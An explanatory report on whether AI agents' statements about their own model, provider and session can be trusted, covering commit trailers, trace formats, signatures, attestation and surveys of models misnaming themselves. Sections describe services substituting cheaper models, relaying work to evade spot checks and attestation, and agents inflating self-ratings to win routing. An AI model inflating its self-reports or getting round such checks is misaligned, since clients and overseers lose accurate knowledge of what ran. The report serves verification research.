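# Can what AI agents say about their own model, provider and session be trusted or verified?

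## What agents declare about themselves, and who writes each field

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to carry out a task. The model reads the task, calls a tool such as a file editor or a command line, reads the result, and continues until its reply signals that the task is finished. Software developers now give agents whole jobs, from small bug fixes to new features. The code they get back often comes with the names of the agent, the model and the company that ran the model, and sometimes a link to the run. Declared provenance means whatever an agent, or the software running it, states about the model, provider and session behind an output.

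Such a statement can come from several parties. The model is the trained network that produces the text. The harness is the program around it, which sends prompts, runs tools and often writes the metadata. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) treats model and harness as the two components of any agent. The provider is the company whose servers run the model. An endpoint is a network address that accepts prompts and returns answers under a stated model name. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. A session is one continuous run, with its prompts, tool calls and replies, usually under an identifier. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models, serves them and publishes a harness, Claude Code, but Claude Code can also reach the models through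 Amazon's or Google's cloud.

People want this information for different reasons. An engineer may want to find out which agent session deleted a storage folder in Amazon's cloud, an example from Steele (2026), *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*. Researchers need to separate machine-written code from human code. Before agents left labels, Robbes and colleagues recount, the company GitClear could only compare code from before and after the release of GitHub Copilot, so it could not separate the effect of AI from other changes over those years. Claude Code calculates an organisation's spending from a price table keyed by model, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, so a wrong model name gives a wrong figure. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent,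 and adds that each purpose may call for different information. The engineer mostly needs the session, an accountant needs the model and provider, and a court would probably start with the operator.

### One record, four writers

Suppose an agent fixes a date-parsing bug and attaches the following record to the change. All the names are invented.

```
Agent:     Patchwright 2.3
Model:     larch-4.1
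Provider:  Northmere
Session:   7f3c91e0
Time:      2026-12-02T09:14:31Z
```

Any of four writers may have supplied the line "Model: larch-4.1", and the line looks identical in each case. The agent may therefore not have written everything in what is called its self-report.

The model may have generated a field's value as text. Robbes and colleagues found that agents often write the descriptions of their own code changes. According to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), the model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex also writes the credit line, following an instruction that the harness puts in the prompt. The model can draw only on the text in its prompt, including anything the harness put there, and on what its weights retain from training. It can't observe the remote server running it or tell whether a router sent the request to another machine. If the name "larch-4.1" appears in the prompt,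 the model will probably copy it correctly, but otherwise the line is a guess.

A harness can fill the field with ordinary program code instead. Qwen Code, a coding agent built around Alibaba's Qwen models, does this in the component that runs shell commands, according to a proposed change to the program by the contributor afarber (2025). The harness has direct access to the model name it requested, the address it contacted, the computer's clock and the session identifier, which it typically generated itself. It has no access to what happened at that address after the request arrived. A harness can therefore get the session and time lines in the sample record right on its own, but it has to rely on the service at that address for the model line.

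The provider's server also returns a model name with each answer, and the harness may copy that name into the record. Of the four writers, only the provider can check which weights were loaded, and only if it uses its own machines. A reseller that forwards prompts to another company sees only the reply and the model name in it. No provider can see what happens to the answer afterwards, such as whether a person rewrites the code before saving it or discards it.

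Finally, the operator can type the string. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (2026) gives four settings that make git, the standard tool for recording code changes, list "Codex" with an openai.com address as both author and committer. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* uses "Jane Doe" as the example value for the credit line, which shows how little the software checks. Operators can observe what they configured and what they pay for, but not what the endpoint served. A typed string also stays the same when the setup changes. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* suggests a setting that writes "gpt-5-codex" into every credit line, so an operator who moves to a newer model without updating the setting will keep crediting the old one.

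### Where the fields live

The usual place to name a coding agent is the commit, a saved change with a short description. A commit trailer is a line at the end of that description, such as "Co-authored-by", that anyone can write or delete. Robbes and colleagues also found agent names in the author field, in the names of branches (parallel lines of work), in labels on pull requests (proposals to merge a change), and in dedicated bot accounts. Codex, for example, starts its branch names with "codex/". A pull request from a bot account is somewhat better evidence than a trailer, because GitHub itself records which account opened it.

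Different harnesses name different things in their trailers. Codex's default credits the product, "Codex", with no model. Claude Code's trailer names the model, for instance "Claude Opus 5.5", and can be removed with one setting, according to a guide on the blog VelvetShark. In the Linux kernel project, an "Assisted-by" label has carried a model name. Jonathan Corbet proposed using plain "LLM" instead in July, and Ryabitsev (2026) suggested in reply that the label also list what the LLM was used for, such as design or tests, still without an exact model. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes commits that list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a further trailer that links to the session logs. A count of trailers across projects therefore mixes products with models.

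These fields also appear in agent profiles. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often conflate when they talk about identity: the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration, with its instructions and tools), the workload (one running process) and the delegated identity (the permission someone granted). In the sample record, "larch-4.1" is a model and "Patchwright 2.3" is an agent, and thousands of copies of Patchwright 2.3 might be running at once. An agent card describes the configuration, and a model card describes the weights. The paper classes the model card as a disclosure, which gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card.

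The third place is the reply from the endpoint. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs emit about their own running. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one field for the model the software requested and another for the model "actually used". In its examples, the general name "gpt-4" resolves to the dated version "gpt-4-0613", so a mismatch need not be suspicious. A log that holds only the requested name doesn't show which model was used. The name of the model used ordinarily comes from the provider's reply, so relying on it means trusting the provider.

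The provider field is even less reliable. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, software should fill it in from its "best knowledge", and the value may differ from the real provider. This can happen because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program that uses OpenAI's software library may be sending requests to another company.

Several Claude Code settings can affect whether the model name shown or recorded matches the model that runs. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a variable that sends all requests through a proxy. Another setting maps Anthropic's model names to a cloud company's own names, for purposes such as cost allocation. An administrator can relabel entries in the model menu without changing the models themselves. Claude Code ignores such labels in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded repository cannot rename the menu entries. Users can also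 set a list of fallback models. When the main model is overloaded, Claude Code shows a notice, switches to the next model on the list for the rest of the turn, and tries the main one again at the next message. A session can thus contain work by two models, and a record with room for only one model name will then be incomplete even if nobody made a mistake.

### Session identifiers

Harnesses put session identifiers in environment variables, the named values that one program passes to the programs it starts. Steele lists three: `AMP_THREAD_ID` from the coding agent Amp, `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` and `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. The software library *agent cli detector* reads equivalents from Cursor, Antigravity, Kiro, Kilo, Copilot and Replit. Codex adds its identifier to every shell command it runs, according to the documentation of a similar library, *detect-coding-agent*. Vercel, a web-hosting company,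 is promoting a common variable, `AI_AGENT`, that any tool can set to identify itself. Microsoft's *CodingAgentDetector.cs* already checks for it to label usage statistics.

These identifiers are useful because a harness sets them automatically, but they can go stale. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code updates the value for shell commands when the user clears the conversation, but a helper server it started earlier keeps the identifier from its own launch, and after some kinds of restart a helper may receive the startup identifier instead of the resumed one. Inheritance also causes confusion, because a test suite that an agent launches passes the agent's marker to every program the tests start.

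Steele's demonstration carries the identifier from an engineer's laptop into Amazon's activity log. The log entry holds the agent's name, its session, the laptop's serial number and a field called `agent_evidence`, whose value, `env`, means that the agent's name came from environment variables. Apple's App Attest feature lets the receiving server check that an untampered copy of Steele's program sent the information, but it does not check the variables that the program read. Steele calls the detection "best-effort", since a malicious agent could launch a tool with those variables cleared. The detection is good enough for finding a lost storage folder, because agents generally have no reason to hide their identity.

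A session identifier is less useful to someone who can't access the session. Robbes and colleagues report that Codex adds links to its execution traces to pull requests, but the traces are on OpenAI's servers and require a login. Someone without access can't check whether the session listed in the record produced the code.

### Formats that link code to a model and a conversation

A trailer covers a whole commit, which may mix human and machine work. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last touched a line, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) identifies this gap as the reason for early interest in a new kind of record. It reviews one such format, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification that the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January as a request for comments.

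An Agent Trace record lists files and, under each file, the conversations that contributed to it. Each conversation can have a web address, a contributor type (human, AI, mixed or unknown), a model identifier in the form provider/model-name, and the ranges of lines it produced. It can also have links to the session and the prompt. To find where a line came from, a reader uses git to find the revision that last changed it, fetches the record for that revision, and looks for the range that contains the line.

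Very little of this is compulsory. The top level requires only a version, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files. The smallest valid record in the specification identifies lines 1 to 50 of one file as written by an AI, with no model or conversation. There is no field for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check. Cursor also does not specify how records are stored. A record may include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the lines, but this is meant for tracking code that moves around a file and does not protect the model name next to it. The specification's sample records give their version as "0.1.0", although its own rules accept only two numbers with a point between them.

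Other formats divide the work differently. Git AI installs hooks, small programs that run whenever an agent writes or edits a file, and attaches line-by-line authorship when the code is committed. It can also keep the prompts, so that a developer can later look up the reasons behind a line. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes headers that go either in the commit description or in git notes, which attach to a commit without lengthening its visible message. A draft internet standard by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines the attribution of files with the replay of the session that produced them, two records that are usually kept separately.

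All of these make a declaration more detailed, but not necessarily more believable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, distinguishes how a record was created from how well it resists later alteration. The two properties are independent, so a record can be signed to protect it from tampering even if its content was a guess. The survey found little reporting of records with such protection.

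### How a field goes wrong

The sample record could be false in three ways. Forgery is a deliberately false declaration, as when a contractor runs a cheaper model but types "larch-4.1" because the client is paying for that model. An honest error comes from a bug, a default setting or stale data. For example, the harness might fall back to a smaller model for one turn and still print the name from its settings file. Identity confusion occurs when a model's output identifies it as another model or as another company's product, as when larch-4.1 is told to sign its work and outputs the name of a competitor's product.

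Identity confusion can begin only in text the model writes, although a harness may then copy the mistake into a more structured field. Anyone who can edit the text can forge it, including a person who rewrites the commit months later. Model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one named, may be forgery or an honest error, depending on intent. When it happens, the harness and the operator downstream can both do their part correctly and still produce a false record.

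Missing fields are harder to classify, because a trailer can be absent due to a bug, because the user switched it off, or because a person wrote the code by hand. The Qwen Code bug that afarber fixed left the trailer out whenever a command began by changing directory. It didn't produce a false line, but anyone who took the unlabelled commits for human work would have been wrong.

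## Theory: how much a declaration can prove

The Patchwright record names larch-4.1 as its model. How much a reader should trust this depends on what a service running a different model would have written. If that service would also have written "larch-4.1", the line is little evidence of which model was running.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts a number on this. Take some invented figures. Before reading the record, a client thinks there is a 90% chance that the service runs the model it names. Services that run larch-4.1 always state the name, and services that have substituted a cheaper model state it 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 services, then, 900 run the model and state its name, and 95 of the other 100 state it too. The client sees 995 identical statements, of which 900 are true:

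(0.90 × 1.00) / (0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.905

The statement has raised the client's confidence from 90% to about 90.5%. Suppose the client instead tests the service's answers, using a test that detects 95% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of honest services.

| Evidence | Chance if larch-4.1 runs | Chance if another model runs | Belief afterwards that larch-4.1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
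| Service states the name | 100% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Service passes the test | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Service fails the test | 5% | 95% | 32.1% |

A pass is 19 times as likely from an honest service as from a substituting one, whereas the bare statement is only about 1.05 times as likely. After one failed test (last row), there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the service was honest, because honest services are much more common to begin with, so an accusation at that point would be hasty. Real tests have their own error rates. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports a false accusation rate of 7% when providers add hidden instructions to the prompt.

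Economists call a message that costs nothing to send "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such a message is informative, using the example of a company that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing from her answer. Similarly, a reseller that charges for larch-4.1 has a reason to say it is serving that model whether or not it is, while a developer who labels commits for their own later use has no reason to mislabel them.

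In a middle case, Sally would like to exaggerate a little. Precise claims then fail, because she adds to her claim whatever the company subtracts from it. Broad categories can still work, since claiming the next category up may land her in a job she can't handle. By analogy, a provider with a slight motive to exaggerate might be believable about a model's general size but not about its exact version.

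Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) contrasts cheap talk with "hard" information, where the messages a sender can send depend on the facts. An agent's statement that its model is "larch-4.1" is cheap talk, because anyone can type that name. Most technical proposals for verifying agents are attempts to find a message that a service can produce only if it ran the model it names.

### Agents that rate themselves

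Agents have a stronger incentive to make false declarations when those declarations decide who gets the work. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a protocol in which agents present identity cards with a model name and quality scores, and attach a self-reported confidence score to each result. A trial combined three models' answers on 15 tasks, and noisy confidence records made the combined answers worse than having no records.

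*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026), a follow-up, examines agents that deliberately inflate their self-ratings. Its main experiment is a simulation with no language models. Ten agents have true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven report their quality to within 0.02, and three add 0.35 to 0.45, which puts them at the top of the ranking. A router then assigns 100 tasks under each of three rules. Choosing the highest self-rating sent every task to the inflating agents and gave an average output quality of 0.55, while choosing at random gave 0.68. The router did worse with the ratings than without them, which Prakash calls the "provenance paradox".

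The third rule, "attested" routing, scored 0.95, but the router read the true quality directly, without using a verification system, so the score represents the value of perfect verification. The paradox also depends on the settings. Self-ratings did worse than chance in 10 of the 36 combinations Prakash tried, mostly where at least 30% of the agents inflated their scores by a medium or large amount.

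Prakash then measured real answers from three Claude set-ups: Sonnet, the smaller Haiku, and a Haiku restricted to one or two sentences. The experimenter gave the restricted Haiku an inflated rating of 0.95, the highest of the three. On ten reasoning tasks, with Sonnet as the judge, routing by rating scored 8.90 out of 10 and random choice scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet also scored 9.30, so the test was too small or too easy to give a good estimate of the size of the effect. Sonnet was also judging its own answers. Because the inflated rating was assigned, the trial doesn't show that models inflate their ratings unprompted.

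*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) comes closer to that question. It considers language models that act as merchants and, under pressure to beat a rival, may falsely describe products as "organic" or "clinically tested". Neither author studied false model names. But where clients choose an agent for its model, the name works as a quality rating, and there is much the same incentive to falsify it.

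### What a signature adds

Suppose Patchwright signs its record. The signing software computes a hash of the text and combines it with a private key to make the signature. A reader recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, this assures the reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. If someone changes "larch-4.1" in the record months later, the check will fail.

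The line may still have been false on the day Patchwright signed it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a web standard for signed claims, warns that verifying a credential does not establish that its claims are true. In the example above, a substituting service can sign the false name as easily as type it. If 95% of substituting services sign it, the client's belief stays at 90.5%.

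Language models tend to read more into a signature than it proves. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had a coding agent choose between two software packages. One package's description falsely claimed that its rival was no longer in development. The agent picked the package with the false claim in all 72 trials. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature only linked the package to its publisher and was not evidence about the rival. Labelling each description as the publisher's own words didn't help either. The agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the claim.

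Louck and colleagues suggest asking whether a speaker has "standing" to make a claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare that a competitor's package is dead. This rule wouldn't catch false claims that speakers make about themselves, such as a provider misnaming its own model. But it suggests that the provider should write the model line, because a harness that names a remote model is describing somebody else's server.

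### From the key to the output

A valid signature on the record supports the claim "larch-4.1 wrote this patch" only if three other things are true: the key belongs to the agent, the agent used larch-4.1, and larch-4.1 produced this patch. If each is true 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are true only about 86% of the time.

Anyone who copies the key can sign as Patchwright, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential. One defence is to make a credential usable only by the program that received it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) finds that this protection is only as strong as the check that identified the program. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the key in security hardware, under the control of a separate program that signs only for processes it launched. If a session moves from a laptop to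 the cloud, the agent there gets a new credential, and the original key stays on the laptop.

The link from agent to model is harder to verify. Current methods authenticate what Otsuka and colleagues call the container, such as a token or certificate, but not the model's weights or instructions. Otsuka and colleagues describe one proposal that puts a hash of the weights into the agent's identity document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. This works only if something trustworthy hashes the weights that are actually running, which a harness that calls a remote endpoint can't do.

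*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a scheme in which the hosting software signs a hash of every output it releases. The agent neither holds the key nor fills in the signed fields. If the hosting software can be trusted, a reader can confirm that a particular deployer released exactly these bytes, but must still trust the deployer about which model wrote them.

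This leaves room for a relay. When a client sends Patchwright a task, the harness can forward it to a cheaper model without telling the client. The harness then signs the returned patch, along with the label "larch-4.1", using Patchwright's genuine key, and every signature check passes. A service could also forward suspected test questions to the real larch-4.1 and give ordinary work to the substitute.

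Asking for a fresh signature doesn't solve this, as *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* showed for personal computers. Many contain a security chip that signs a report of the software loaded on the machine. The user sends a random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. In Parno's "cuckoo attack", malware on the user's computer forwards the request to the attacker's own computer, where a genuine chip signs a clean report. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, but not that the chip is in the user's computer.

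Parno considered two defences and found that neither works. Disconnecting the network doesn't help, because an attacker who owns the second chip can extract its key and build it into the malware. Timing the reply fails because the chips took half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the Earth about four times. Language models often take longer, and their response times vary with load, so timing is unlikely to expose a relay between models.

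Newer designs use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that can sign a measurement of the software loaded in it. A signed statement about what ran, made by something other than the agent, is called an attestation. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs derive the same secret key only if they are on the same machine, so a report relayed from another machine fails the check. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes including the connection's key in the signed report, which ties the report to the connection in use. These measures stop someone from using another machine's report, but the protected program can still call another model if its code allows that, so somebody also has to inspect the code.

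### Agent, session or message

A declaration can be true of an agent or a session but false of a single message. If the record for session 7f3c91e0 names larch-4.1, but a fallback model wrote two of the 40 replies, the record is still right that larch-4.1 ran in the session. But an engineer who traces a bug to one of those two replies and relies on the record will blame the wrong model.

A check at the start of a session can also go out of date. Otsuka and colleagues describe agents that attackers hijack mid-session with planted text, while the credentials remain valid. A provider could also switch models mid-session without telling the client. Spot checks catch this only if there are enough of them. If a service substitutes another model for a random 5% of messages, a client who checks ten messages with a perfect test will miss every substitution about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth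 power).

Signing each message separately narrows the claim to that message. Liu and Yu's format has labels to show whether a signature covers a session, a turn, a tool call or a set number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their prototype has no session identifiers or sequence numbers, so it can't yet detect when someone moves a signed message from one session to another. The added delay was small in their cloud trial, at about 3.7 milliseconds to issue the evidence and 5 to verify it, not counting network encryption and the model's own running time.

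### The case for declaring anyway

Declarations take almost no effort to make, but most parties that make them may have no motive to lie. A false label in a team's own repository mainly hurts that team. Farrell and Rabin also note people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Such honesty makes a declaration stronger evidence. If we keep the 90% starting belief but assume that most services running another model give its real name and only 20% still write "larch-4.1", the same statement now raises belief to about 97.8%.

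A declaration also helps others hold its author accountable. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a recipient can use a signature to show a third party who signed, which makes it hard for the signer to deny the statement later. An unsigned commit trailer is weaker evidence. Suppose a contractor saves $100 on a job by using a cheaper model than it declared and has a 2% chance of being caught. Any penalty above $5,000 makes the lie unprofitable on average, and a signed false statement makes such a penalty much easier to impose.

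Yu designed a marketplace penalty of this kind that relies only on customer complaints, so the platform never needs to know the truth about a product. The merchant models then dropped claims they couldn't back up. Complaints work for a "fully waterproof" jacket because the buyer eventually finds out if it leaks. But a client who receives a working patch from a cheaper model may never notice, so the threat of a penalty for false model names depends on somebody running tests.

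## Experiments that ask a model which model it is

The easiest way to test an endpoint is to ask the model behind it for its name. The model can draw only on its training and its prompt, so its answer depends on which name these make likely.

Much of a model's training uses web text, which includes writing about existing AI assistants. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, basically all early models named themselves ChatGPT because their training data contained no other evidence of what an AI assistant is like. Now that the web describes many assistants, the name a model is most likely to give depends on the context. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a larger survey from later in 2026, notes that an assistant in Chinese text is much more likely to be DeepSeek.

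Developers also train models on the output of other models (distillation). If that output includes replies such as "I'm Claude", the new model may learn to give them too. A developer can counteract this with training examples that pair questions about identity with the right answers. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe a probable case in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. Users had noticed that Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer. When the researchers tested Spark later, it answered every question about its identity with the same few sentences about iFlytek. An outsider can't tell whether iFlytek retrained the model or put those sentences in its prompt.

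### Names that come from the prompt

The system prompt is text that an operator or harness places before the user's first message. A name given there usually overrides the one the model learned in training, and developers rely on this. The "Model self-knowledge" section of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives customers who want Claude to identify itself correctly two sentences to put in the prompt. One names Claude and Anthropic, and the other reads "The current model is Claude Opus 5.5."

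Anthropic does the same in its own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the text that tells Claude Haiku 4.5 its exact name, and notes that updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 also describes the company's products and states that Claude knows nothing about them beyond that description.

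The same weights can therefore give the right version in the Claude app and a guess in another company's tool. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in a forum thread, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, that they had selected Claude Opus but the model answered that it was Sonnet 4.5. The user suspected that the tool was running the wrong model. Another participant replied that Antigravity's prompt doesn't include the model's name, whereas Anthropic's does. The model's answer fits both explanations, so asking it couldn't show which was correct.

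Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, measured how much one line of prompt can change a model's answers. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. In ChatGPT's web interface, GPT-4o put "GPT" with the positive words and "Gemini" with the negative ones 98% of the time. Through the API, with no system prompt, it did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

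When the researchers then added the line "You are ChatGPT" to the prompt, GPT-4o matched "GPT" to words like "I" and "mine", and "Gemini" to words like "they", in 98% of cases. When the line called it Gemini Flash instead, the figure fell to 6%. GPT-4o also rated a proposal for security software differently depending on the line. When told it was Gemini, it gave the proposal 5.88 out of 7 if the software ran on Gemini and 5.60 if it ran on GPT. When told it was ChatGPT, it slightly preferred the GPT version. A wrong name in a system prompt may therefore bias an agent that chooses or reviews AI products, as well as putting a false entry in its records.

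More recent models take on assigned names just as easily. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a study from July 2026, gave seven models a one-line identity. In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with a name other than its own, the model gave that name in at least 90% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself "Kimi", the name of a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot, in all ten of its answers. Models also changed the date they gave for the end of their training data to match the new name, so asking for that date is a poor check.

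A model may still report its true developer if the prompt gives it only a new name. *The Aria Test*, a small trial, used the prompt "You are Aria, who are you?" Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both took the name but still gave Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, as their developers. With its reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected the name. A reseller who wanted to hide a substitution could keep the model from revealing its developer by putting a false one in the prompt too.

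A model can also take its name from the user's question. When Lehr and colleagues asked "Which version of Claude are you?", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered that they were Claude 2.0. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked its models "Are you X?" with ten real names and three invented ones. Models said yes most often to Qwen, Alibaba's model family, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama.

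A client of Patchwright, the invented agent from the earlier sections, can therefore conclude very little from a correct answer. A service that has substituted another model can usually get that model to answer "larch-4.1" by adding one sentence to the prompt.

### How often the name is wrong

Most experiments leave out the system prompt to find out which name a model gives from training alone. Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping at the first confused answer. They often asked in a language foreign to the model's home market, such as Chinese for an American model. Seven models (26%) showed identity confusion, although other counts in the paper imply six or eight.

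Li and colleagues define six types of confusion: a wrong name, links to another company's services, abilities the model lacks, a vague or wrong description of itself, a false tie to a company, and a wrong creator. They observed only four of these, and a wrong creator accounted for 63% of cases. The 26% covers more than false names, because a vague description also counts as confusion. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a narrower figure for newer models in *Just Ask*, where 11 of 41 commercial models (27%) named the wrong developer.

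In the March 2026 survey, each of 102 models received 56 requests in English and Chinese. The survey reports that 38 models named a different model at least once, though its introduction gives the number as 36. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, in 77% of its answers, followed by Kimi K2.5 (39%) and Step 3.5 Flash (27%). *Who do LLMs self identify as* tested 190 models with eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once.

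The share of models that err at least once grows with the number of questions, so the rise from 26% to 60% doesn't mean that models have become more error-prone. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.5% of its answers has about a 25% chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, and an 80% chance in 320. The error rate per answer is more informative. In the larger survey, 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. A minority of models must therefore produce most of the errors. One of them, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers.

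The number of wrong names also varied with the language of the question, with the fewest in English and the most in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. One would expect this pattern if developers concentrate their identity training on the languages most of their customers use.

Hidden prompts complicate all such measurements. Both surveys used OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, some of which add their own text to the prompt. The larger survey tested for this by sending the word "hi" and checking how many tokens the service counted. A count above ten meant that someone had probably added text. Only 180 of the 238 models had at least one provider that passed this test. For the other 58, a client can't tell whether a name in the answer comes from the model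 or from text that the provider inserted.

Even without hidden text, how often a model gives a wrong name can vary with the provider. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic or Amazon, and the survey doesn't explain why. The rate can also change within days. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered "Claude" in four of ten runs of the persona study. Three days later it answered "Kimi" in all ten. The researchers suspect a fix on Moonshot's servers, which would mean the service changed while the model name stayed the same.

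Persistent questioning produces much higher rates of false answers. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions, some set in fictional scenes, and asked up to three follow-up questions when a model avoided answering. The share of conversations with a direct false statement ranged from zero to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check found that it was inconsistent in separating direct statements from hedged or role-played ones. Users who ask plainly will probably see fewer errors. Grok 4.1 Fast had a rate near zero, but hidden text in its prompt may partly explain this. The March survey had excluded Grok 4.1 because every available provider added such text.

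What a client can conclude from an unexpected name depends on how the genuine model usually answers. Kimi K2.5 often gives a wrong name, nearly always Claude, so a client who pays for it and gets the reply "I'm Claude" has little reason to suspect a different model. A name that the genuine model never gives would be a better reason for suspicion, and such answers are sometimes right. For example, one endpoint sold under a false label correctly gave its model's name as Gemma 4, a Google model.

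### Developer, family, version and precision

"Which model are you?" can be a question about the developer (Anthropic), the family (Claude), the exact version (Claude Opus 5.5), or the precision (how many bits the provider uses to store each weight). Models answer the broad questions much more accurately than the narrow ones.

Lehr and colleagues asked four reasoning models about their identity. The models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model name. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) similarly found in December 2026 that the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, identified with the right family but not with the right version or size class, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

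This gap is likely to persist. When a company trains a new model, the web has a lot of text about its predecessors and almost none about the model itself. The company can reuse the same training data to teach each model its family name, but it would have to add the version for each new model, and it may not choose the final name until late. Putting the version in the system prompt is simpler. Numerical precision is even harder to train in, because a provider can compress the weights after training, so a model could report its precision reliably only if somebody put it in the prompt.

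Most of the error rates above understate how often models get their exact version wrong. *Who do LLMs self identify as* counts an answer as wrong only if it names a different family, so Claude Opus 4.8 could call itself Claude Sonnet 4 without being marked wrong. A provider can save money by replacing a large Claude model with a smaller one. The smaller model would truthfully answer "Claude", so the client couldn't detect the replacement by asking.

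### Whether a wrong name shows copying

When another developer's model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, people often infer that the developer copied the model it names. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026), for example, links Kimi's "Hi, I'm Claude" to imitation and distillation in the AI industry. "Copying" may mean that a company relabeled another company's model or deliberately trained on its answers. The developer may also have copied nothing on purpose, and the web text used in training may have contained many conversations with Claude that users had posted.

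Li and colleagues tested whether the confused models were relabelled versions of other models. They gave the confused models questions from a public dataset and compared how often each part of speech occurred in the answers. These frequencies were very similar for two sizes of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model, but mostly differed between models from different companies. The researchers therefore concluded that the confused models were separate models and that the wrong names were hallucinations, or false statements the models had made up.

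The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. A model can learn from ChatGPT's answers and still use nouns and verbs at different rates than ChatGPT does, so the test can't rule out distillation. Its results also varied somewhat with the questions, since DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set and different on others.

If a model consistently gives the same wrong name, that is some evidence that it was distilled from the model it names. A model with no trained identity should give many different wrong names, as Perceptron Mk1 did when it gave more than a dozen. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. The persona study also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the start of Kimi K3's answers and let the model continue. Kimi K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101",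 which Greenblatt says real Claude models never give for themselves. The user in the Antigravity thread did report a dated identifier from a Claude model, though the tool's prompt may have contained it.

Other evidence points away from distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has identified itself in Chinese as both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and a Claude model has also said it was Qwen, but Anthropic probably didn't build Claude from all three. Greenblatt found that most of the answers in which Kimi K3 called itself Claude came from one wording of the question, and that Kimi K3's hidden reasoning was closer in style to that of OpenAI's models than to Claude's.

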